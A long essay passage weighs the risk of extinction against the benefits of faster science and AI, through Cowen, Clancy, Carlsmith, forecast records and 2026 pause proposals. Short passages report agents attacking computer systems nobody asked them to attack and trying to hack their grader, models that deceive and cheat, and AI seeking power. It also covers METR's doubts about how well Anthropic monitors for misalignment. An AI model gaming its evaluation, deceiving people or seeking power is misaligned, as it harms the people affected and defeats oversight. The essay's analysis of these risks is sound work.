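The experts' figure for d is like adding another year of Covid, at its 2021 death rate, about every three years. Even so, science easily passes the test if we leave out extinction. In Clancy's preferred version of the model, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year using the superforecasters' figures, and 48 times as much using the experts'. The benefit disappears only when d reaches 0.13 percent, which is more than three times the experts' figure and would be like a plague that killed half of humanity every 380 years.

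### Why extinction decides the answer

Deaths in a pandemic that humanity survives are a loss of the same general size as the lives that medicine saves, so the two can balance. Extinction also removes everything that would have come afterwards. Let B be the benefit of a year of science and V the value of the future that extinction would destroy, both measured in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. If δ is the yearly chance of extinction during the dangerous period, faster science does more harm than good when

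$$\delta V > B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V > \frac{B}{\delta}$$

Clancy's results imply that B is about 0.03 years, or 11 days, on the superforecasters' figures and about 8 days on the experts'. Dividing by their chances of extinction, he gets limits of about 19,000 years for the superforecasters and only 95 years for the experts. (A simpler model of health raises these to about 91,000 and 472.)

Cowen guesses that civilization will last another 700 or 800 years, which is between the two limits. If he is right and life stays about as good as it is now, he should want faster science according to the superforecasters' figures but slower science according to the experts'. Someone who expects a million good years should want slower science according to either set of figures.

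Clancy sides with the superforecasters, for three reasons. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks; among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent and the worst fifth at 7 percent. The participants most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests they are generally pessimistic. Finally, in an earlier study, experts' answers about biological attacks between 2013 and 2022 implied between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, but only one seems to have happened.

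The evidence of general pessimism is the most persuasive of these. People whose views are close to the average will find it easier to guess what others think, and a single attack is almost no evidence about extinction. The superforecasters also made a large mistake in the other direction. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Underestimating AI progress matters for biology because AI may supply the laboratory skills that would-be attackers have lacked.

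Clancy gives the experts a one in four chance of being right. Even if they are, he thinks a pause may come too late to help, because the dangerous discoveries may already be in print. He also thinks faster science may shorten the dangerous period by producing defenses sooner. He gives each of these possibilities even odds and arrives at a chance of about 6 percent that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

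Even a 6 percent chance that the experts' estimate of extinction risk is right still implies a risk of about one in 70,000 for the extra year. With a benefit of around ten days, faster science would then be harmful if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years. Clancy considers it equally likely that faster science would reduce the risk, which could offset this harm. He declines to work out the total because he distrusts models so far from anything people have experienced. He advises policymakers to pursue faster science and lower risk through separate programs, and to worry about the conflict between them only in unusually dangerous fields, such as research that makes viruses more transmissible.

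His model also shows how much protection would remove the conflict between speed and safety. Speeding up science by a year adds one dangerous year. At a 2 percent yearly chance of leaving the present era, the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average, so a program that also cut the yearly extinction risk by one-fiftieth, or 2 percent, would leave the total risk unchanged. A year of ordinary science lowers everyday death rates by only about 0.26 percent. If general research did no better against engineered viruses, it would fall well short of 2 percent, but a program that spent enough on vaccines, detection and clean air might reach it.

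## Acting when nobody can estimate the risk

Tyler Cowen distrusts estimates of the danger from AI, much as Clancy distrusts models of extinction, and concludes that we should go ahead with AI. His critics reply that we can't know a technology is safe if we don't know how dangerous it is.

### Taking the plunge

Cowen (2023) argued that most living Americans have never experienced a truly radical change in technology, and that AI will be one. When printing began, nobody foresaw that it would lead to the scientific revolution, but also to religious wars and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have both fire and the printing press.

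He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. He thinks people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easy to describe and a coherent future is hard to imagine. He does support, and has helped fund, work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

1. Nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical new technology.
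2. AI is a radical new technology.
3. So every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including extinction.
4. Standing still is not an option, because the calm of recent decades is ending anyway and China would carry on without us.
5. AI offers immense benefits, including help with other existential risks.
6. So we should "take the plunge".

The blogger Scott Alexander named the third step the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

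1. Uncertainty about an event doesn't make it unlikely. For that we need a base rate, meaning how often such things have happened before, or some other argument.
2. The possible base rates for AI point in opposite directions, and Cowen hasn't argued for one over another.
3. So Cowen has given no reason to think extinction unlikely.

Alexander is right about this step. Suppose AI's future could take any of 1,000 detailed courses, each with a 0.1 percent chance. Each is a distant possibility, but if 330 end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 33 percent, which is Alexander's own estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, made a similar point. He thinks most futures in which machines far outthink people go badly for people, so his worry doesn't depend on any particular story.

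Alexander's reply doesn't show that the risk is high, and neither side can get a probability from complete ignorance. He goes too far when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. By that rule, extinction, permanent tyranny and utopia would each get 50 percent, which adds up to 150 percent.

### Base rates, rivals and false alarms

Cowen could repair his argument with a favorable base rate. Alexander himself suggested one: none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone. But if each had carried a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk of 5 percent per invention but poor evidence against 1 percent. Cowen could probably accept 1 percent. If civilization would otherwise last about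 750 years, as he guesses, a 1 percent risk shortens its expected future by 7.5 years, and AI might well be worth that. For someone who expects civilization to last a million years, the expected loss is 10,000 years.

Alexander countered with the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor, which would make the base rate about 100 percent. He meant only to show how easily people can pick a comparison that suits them. The comparison is weak because the earlier species didn't design the later ones or test them first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the comparison Cowen needs by classing AI with electricity and the internet, and they object to treating it like a separate species. But whether they are right depends on how AI systems behave, which is the kind of detailed question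 Cowen wants people to stop arguing about.

Cowen's fourth premise also needs support. He is an agnostic, yet he predicts that the calm will end soon, that no international agreement is possible, and that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh the bad. Mowshowitz illustrated the problem of rivals with figures that he did not endorse, a 50 percent chance of extinction if America builds advanced AI quickly and 75 percent if China does. On those figures, if stopping in America carried no other risk, it would be safer than building quickly whenever the chance of China going ahead was below two-thirds. Cowen therefore needs a fairly confident forecast of Chinese policy.

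Even if we can't stop, we can choose how carefully to proceed. Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane that might not land, and answered that we have to leave the ground anyway. Mowshowitz replied that if everyone has to fly eventually, we should work on airplane safety first. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner shared Cowen's view of China and opposed the six-month pause that some were then demanding. He thought disarmament agreements are unstable when technology changes fast, because a cheat can quickly overtake everyone else. But he drew a different lesson from history than Cowen did. Stray geese nearly set off nuclear warning systems during the Cold War, so he argued that anyone building a more powerful weapon should be sure they can control it. He proposed a crash program of alignment research with billion-dollar budgets, and independent tests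 of powerful models before release.

Finally, Cowen has to show that precautions do too much harm if the alarm turns out to be false. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, argues that the worriers are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk. This is a serious objection to a worldwide ban, which might need a lot of policing. It is a much weaker objection to Aschenbrenner's proposals, which would cost some money and might delay a few products.

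### Models and markets

Cowen also asked people worried about AI risk for a formal model. He said, in remarks quoted in the online discussion *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, that anyone worried about Covid or climate change can look at models and test them against data, but that twenty years of talk about AI had not produced such a model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had in fact published a simple one in 2021. He split the danger into six steps and estimated the chance of each, given the ones before, by 2070. They were that people can build AI capable of planning and acting strategically (65 percent), that they have strong reasons to build it (80), that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones (40), that some systems seek power in very harmful ways (65), that they permanently disempower humanity (40), and that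 this is an existential catastrophe (95). Multiplying gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%$$

This is useful because it shows where people disagree, but it isn't what Cowen asked for. The six numbers are judgments, and raising or lowering the first five by ten points changes the answer to 12 or 2 percent. Economists such as Jones and Gan have since built more elaborate models, but they too assume the level of danger instead of measuring it.

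Cowen's demand for a model of the risk may be impossible to meet in advance. One reader compared it to asking prehistoric ground sloths for a model of the threat from chimpanzees. No trend in sloth deaths would have warned them, and the suggestion that a relative of the chimpanzee might invent weapons would have been speculation. Nobody has a tested model showing that advanced AI is safe, either.

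More recently Cowen has asked people worried about AI for predictions that investors can act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly bullish, and that buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia paid off well. Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, then linked to a rejoinder that nobody would lend money at 5 percent if the future held either doom or soaring stock prices.

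The rejoinder has some merit, because a chance of extinction ought to raise interest rates, as the hazard rate does in the Ramsey rule. If lenders saw a one in three chance of extinction within ten years, they would want about four extra percentage points a year. At one in ten, they would want about one point, which would be hard to detect among the other things that move interest rates. Interest rates also reflect investors' beliefs, and investors have little reason to study extinction risk because nobody could collect afterward.

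### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Cowen's first premise, that nobody can predict such things, can be partly tested. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Cowen had also dismissed forecasts of rapid AI progress, then changed his mind about a year later. According to a Cato Institute podcast transcript, Cowen has since signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

The most useful recent test is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, in which he scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

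| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
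| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most, which is awkward for Clancy, who preferred the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

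These misses aren't independent, since most of them have the same cause, a faster trend that began in 2024. But not every forecast was too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July. Still, people who extended recent trends did much better than those who expected AI to stall. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls that the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent. Alexander accepts that progress will level off someday, but sees no good argument for any particular stopping point.

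So Cowen's premise is too strong for AI's abilities over a year or two. Over longer periods, the researchers' error of nearly thirty years supports him, but it isn't reassuring, because it leaves less time to prepare than their forecast implied.

None of the scored questions was about catastrophe. Forecasters can predict a test score by extending a series of measurements, but to predict harm they must also predict what AI systems will try to do, who will use them and whether safeguards will work. AI's effects on the world can also lag far behind its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

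In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) nevertheless argues that people who have been right about AI for ten years deserve our trust when they warn of catastrophe. They do deserve a hearing, and their record refutes one common reason for ignoring them, that AI will never be capable enough to be dangerous. But it doesn't settle much else. If we raise Carlsmith's first step from 65 percent to certainty and keep the others the same, his estimate of the risk rises from 5 percent to 8 percent.

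People who expected fast progress also disagree widely about the danger. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over twenty years, far below Alexander's 33 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. In the same month, Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, wrote that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. Christiano and Decker could both be right, since Christiano's figure has no three-year limit and a disaster need not kill everyone, so three years without a disaster would be only limited evidence about the danger.

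### Is growth easier to steer?

Crawford's doubts are broader than Cowen's and less absolute. In 2021 he wrote that he supports specific safety measures but thinks we can't predict and control future risks well enough to justify slowing progress. He found it much more obvious that we could add one or two percentage points to annual growth than that we could stop an AI catastrophe. Growth has a long history, plenty of data and room for trial and error, while safety researchers may discover too late that they worked on the wrong problem.

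One respondent argued that the same doubt applies to speeding up progress. Nobody can run the world economy twice to see whether a policy worked, so economists rely on indirect evidence, just as safety researchers do. Safety researchers have one advantage, because they can train an AI system, test a proposal and see the result within hours or weeks. The respondent conceded that safety work might be ten times as likely to be misdirected, but not a thousand times.

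Crawford is right that there is better data on growth. But in a country that now grows by 2 percent a year, one or two extra percentage points would mean growing 50 to 100 percent faster, and even Cowen admits that economists know better how to damage growth than how to raise it. Safety experiments are also limited, because researchers can run them only on systems weak enough to test safely. The earlier comparison of growth with survival suggests that the tenfold handicap would be decisive if civilization lasts 750 years but would hardly matter if it lasts a million.

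### Who has to prove what

When there is this little evidence, the outcome often depends on who has to provide it. A precautionary rule requires the people who want to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, took this position in 2023 when he said that companies shouldn't scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. A presumption for innovation instead requires critics to show first that the technology is dangerous. Cowen favors this presumption and says the worriers need a more convincing case.

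To see how the two rules work, imagine a vaccine that spreads from person to person. It has worked perfectly in trials on a hundred islands, and releasing it worldwide would save a million lives a year. But it might mutate into something that kills everyone, and nobody could recall it.

The precautionary rule forbids the release, perhaps forever, since no number of island trials can prove that the vaccine is safe everywhere. Meanwhile a million people a year die, which is also irreversible. The presumption for innovation allows the release, because critics can't prove the danger until the disaster happens. Alexander recalls a similar mistake from early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, though nobody had yet done a study. Neither rule takes into account how likely the disaster is or how much harm waiting would do.

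Suppose a one-year study would reveal the flaw if there is one. The delay would lead to a million deaths, or one in 8,000 of the world's people, so the study is worthwhile if the risk is above one in 8,000. We can't tell from the hundred trials whether it is, because they would probably have gone just as well at a risk of one in 500. If we can't decide between a risk of one in 100 and one in 100,000, and treat them as equally likely, the average is about one in 200, which means 40 million expected deaths. The study is then clearly worthwhile, and it remains so unless we are almost 99 percent sure that the lower figure is right. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for it.

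Here uncertainty is a reason to wait, contrary to Cowen's conclusion, because a mistake would do so much more harm than a year's delay. The same calculation also limits how much precaution is justified. Once the study has found no flaw, the risk is lower, and the benefit of another study has to justify another million deaths. If the first study could teach us nothing, the delay would cause deaths for no benefit.

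A sensible compromise is to presume in favor of innovation where people can notice a harm and undo it, and to ask for more evidence where they can't. Mowshowitz roughly does this. He agrees with Cowen about almost every technology and was happy to see people use GPT-4, but he makes an exception for machines more capable than people. The compromise doesn't settle whether delaying AI would teach us enough to justify the delay. Aschenbrenner thought a six-month pause would achieve little at the time, because alignment research was going badly and developers would use the pause to prepare for a bigger training run. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now wants to pause progress on the most advanced AI algorithms and put the effort into security and alignment until they catch up.

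## The dispute over the pace of AI development

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

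No major developer agreed to the pause, and Musk had just founded an AI company. But nobody released a clearly stronger model in the next six months, and Sam Altman told the US Senate in May that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start for six months. The signatories got something like the halt they had asked for, but little of the benefit. Companies kept hiring, buying chips and doing research, and the closest thing to shared rules was a set of voluntary promises that seven of them made to the White House in July.

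In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing a lifesaving AI is a form of murder. He counted only the deaths from delay, although haste can also cause deaths, as it did with anti-arrhythmic heart drugs in the 1980s.

Aschenbrenner opposed the pause but thought that hardly anyone was working on alignment, the problem behind it. He counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world, against perhaps 100,000 people making AI more capable. In July 2023 OpenAI started something like the crash program he had called for. It promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, and Aschenbrenner joined. The team broke up within a year, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to products. Spending heavily on safety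 without slowing down is an attractive compromise, but safety work competes for the chips and engineers that a company in a race wants for making its AI more capable.

### Where moderates agreed

By 2024 the moderates on each side wanted many of the same things. In his exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, Crawford supported thorough testing of AI models before release and monitoring afterwards. He also wanted companies to adopt something like a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Collier, who worked in an office full of AI safety researchers, pointed out that much of their work consisted of developing technology, such as better tests and ways to get useful results from an AI that may be dangerous.

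Collier and Crawford also both wanted lamps that kill germs with ultraviolet light, though for different reasons. Her friends in effective altruism wanted a defense against engineered pandemics, while his friends in the progress movement wanted to get rid of ordinary colds and flu.

Crawford and Collier found it harder to agree on what the government should block. Crawford opposed any new agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, especially one that demanded proof of safety. He also opposed requiring licenses for chips, computing clusters or training runs. He complained that people who talk about steering technology often end up just asking to slow a field down. Collier thought competent regulators can help an industry, as they have in aviation. But she conceded that the 1970s movement against nuclear power grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons, and that people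 who draw attention to a real risk can't easily control how strongly others react.

### One dial

Collier's concession resembles Mowshowitz's 2023 explanation of why some supporters of progress oppose any exception for AI. He was puzzled that Cowen and Andreessen, whom he considers excellent thinkers, had answered fears about AI with such poor arguments. He guessed that they believe in a "Dial of Progress". On this view, the public can't handle fine distinctions, so society can only become more or less permissive about building everything at once, including houses, power plants, medicines and AI. Anyone who warns about AI turns the dial down for everything, and the resulting AI rules would favor established companies and restrict harmless uses without preventing a catastrophe. Someone who believed this would have reason to cheer for all progress in public and discuss the dangers of AI quietly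 with the few people who can do something about them.

Mowshowitz thought the theory was partly true. During the Covid pandemic, people mostly argued over whether to be more or less cautious, although those who cared about details won some sensible distinctions, such as between indoor and outdoor gatherings. If there were only one dial, he would turn it up despite the danger from AI, because a prosperous and confident society would make better decisions about AI. He would much rather have one dial for AI and another for everything else. He thought that if it were easier to build everything else, fewer people would see AI as the last hope for growth.

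The theory is hard to test because it concerns what people privately believe. The history of nuclear power gives it some support. But SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, applies only to companies that train the largest models, and it hasn't made housing or medicine any harder to build. The theory could also make itself true, because if everyone who likes technology opposes every rule for AI, people who dislike technology will write the rules.

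### From a worldwide ban to full speed

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued for their global ban on the grounds that developers train AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't know what goals a system has acquired. They also think humanity will get only one attempt with a system more capable than itself, so they consider tests on weaker systems poor evidence. They would forbid anyone from owning more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without international supervision, outlaw research that makes AI more efficient, and let governments bomb an illegal data center as a last resort.

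These measures are severe, but they follow if almost any superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent has reason to want slower, more careful development, but much less reason to accept so much policing or a ban that might never end.

Others want a halt that ends when certain conditions are met, rather than after a fixed period like the six months proposed in 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. It doesn't specify who would decide whether these conditions are met.

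Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its 2023 responsible scaling policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, goes through complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI policy group, including that the third version of the policy abandoned the commitment to slow or stop alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that sets its own conditions for pausing can also change them, and it has the most reason to do so when its rivals are close behind.

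Supporters of targeted regulation want the law to reduce some of the risk without stopping development. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require government approval of their models. The law is close to what Crawford could accept in 2024. Its weakness is that a company can publish an inadequate plan and continue development.

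Supporters of open acceleration oppose even many of these rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Accelerationists cite the lives that faster AI might save and competition with China. They also suspect that large AI companies want regulation to keep out small ones. This suspicion is reasonable, since complicated rules favor companies with many lawyers, but it is a better argument for exempting small companies than for exempting everyone.

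Andreessen also argued in 2023 that AI won't decide to kill people because it isn't alive. That argument looks weaker now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, didn't require the agents to be alive, though it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

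### Progress and powerful AI

Cowen's opinion of the technology changed more than his advice about it. In April 2025 he said that OpenAI's o3 model was already artificial general intelligence, yet he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, because institutions adapt slowly. If he is right, putting AI off for a year does little harm by the standards of *Stubborn Attachments*, since it would leave incomes only about half a percent lower than otherwise. To show that delay is very harmful, accelerationists would have to show that AI has a much larger effect on growth, or a large effect on health.

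Crawford was also hopeful, and in 2025 he expected AI to turn people into managers who set goals for software agents and check the results. That future depends on people remaining in charge, which the safety side doubts will happen.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank close to the movement, put more of its effort into safety. In 2025 it published The Launch Sequence, a collection of proposals to prepare the country for advanced AI. One proposal would spend $100 million using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code to make it harder to hack. This closely resembles Buterin's defensive acceleration. The institute also opposed selling China the most advanced AI chips. Someone who wants a slowdown can support both policies, because stronger defenses reduce the harm a dangerous AI could do, and a longer lead over China leaves more time to be careful.

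### Companies that ask to go slower

In 2026 some of the strongest calls for a slowdown came from inside the AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 of their employees, warned in July that automated research might make AI advance faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. In September researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and public attention to the subject surged. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown.

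One of them was Amodei, who thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

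Bostrom's timing model also favors a late pause. The argument is convincing for research on the AI models themselves, but less so for laws, inspections and agreements with China. These take years to arrange, and governments could have begun without waiting for a dangerous model. The employees who signed the July statement complained that the world still lacked the tools to slow down deliberately. If governments had started in 2023, they might have had those tools by then.

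Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies need government help with the second step because some forms of coordination between competitors may be illegal. Anthropic committed to the first step by itself.

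### A six-week delay

Amodei (2026) followed this up on November 30 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation. He wants companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and some way to control the pace of the whole industry. He adds that the government should be able to block a model's release and its use inside the company, in passages quoted in a reply by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Crawford objected to powers like these in 2024.

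The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a shorter version, in which it will not use a model that advances the frontier for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted the delay of at least six weeks so that it could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

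Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models while a training run is delayed, so the later run probably starts from a better position.

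The waiting periods have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much they would delay the arrival of superintelligence (ASI).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
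| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

Each wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the delays add up because each new model starts helping with the next one later, and a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about twice that long. If that ratio held for longer waits, the extra year that Amodei hopes for would require a wait of nearly six months after each new model. The two sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, which has very wide uncertainty, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

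In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes Amodei's proposal. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only safe course is to stop the car. After Amodei's first essay, he thought the proposal was to slow down to 50. After the second, he revised the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 12 weeks.

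The six-week delay deserves a little more credit than this. Its main purpose was to make the weights harder to steal, and if they are safer in January, the work was useful however little time it gained. Outsiders can't easily check. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question, which makes them one of the more useful parts of Amodei's plan.

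### Knowing when to stop

A conditional pause needs someone who can tell whether its conditions hold. The best-known candidate is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 Crawford compared it to Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers devised tests for electrical parts and building materials from the late 19th century onward. He credits Underwriters Laboratories with a dramatic fall in fires.

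Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in the company's previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

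This kind of reassurance won't last, because every more capable model weakens it. Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year ago, according to a METR analysis described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). At the old pace, work that now takes six months would take a year. Returning to that pace would therefore delay the next six months of work by six months, while the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by an estimated 37 days in total. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

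The public has to take some of this on trust. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto what they wrote, although it removed nothing. The evaluators saw much more in November, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers. AI is also harder to test than the wires that engineers at Underwriters Laboratories could set fire to, sample after sample, because nobody can repeatedly run a loss of control over AI to see how often it happens.

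To slow AI development, Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He expects endless disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. METR's findings support him on this point. A cap is cruder and would also slow harmless research, but an inspector can enforce it by counting chips.

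### Slowing alone and slowing together

Whether one company should slow down depends on who gets ahead as a result. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic by imagining an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. We can extend the example to slowing down. If a is the chance that Anthropic gets there first, and s and s′ are the chances of success for Anthropic and for its rivals, the overall chance of a good outcome is

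$$a\,s + (1-a)\,s'$$

Suppose that a starts at 50 percent, and that more care adds five percentage points to the chance of success of whoever slows down.

| | Anthropic is first | Success if Anthropic is first | Success if a rival is first | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Anthropic slows a little, alone | 45% | 85% | 60% | 71% |
| Anthropic slows a lot, alone | 30% | 85% | 60% | 68% |
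| Everyone slows | 50% | 85% | 65% | 75% |

Anthropic can slow down by itself until its chance of being first falls to 40 percent. Slowing down further makes the world more dangerous. If everyone slows down, nobody has to give up their place in the race, and the outcome is better than in any of the other scenarios compared.

The result for one company depends mostly on how much safer than its rivals it thinks it is. If Anthropic believed that its rivals were as careful as it was, slowing down unilaterally could not lower the chance of a good outcome. A company has a stronger reason to stay ahead the more confident it is that it is safer than its rivals. This was part of Jones's explanation for why AI companies keep racing, though they can't all be right that they are safer than the others.

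Amodei also wants to stay near the front because he thinks a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that competitors copy this too. Amodei admits that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, so Mowshowitz doubts that the strategy justifies the extra speed. Calvin's list supports this doubt, since it includes computing deals worth $500 billion and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answers that such deals are ordinary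 business and predate his call for a slowdown, and that Anthropic has made sacrifices for safety, such as adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons and supporting SB 53.

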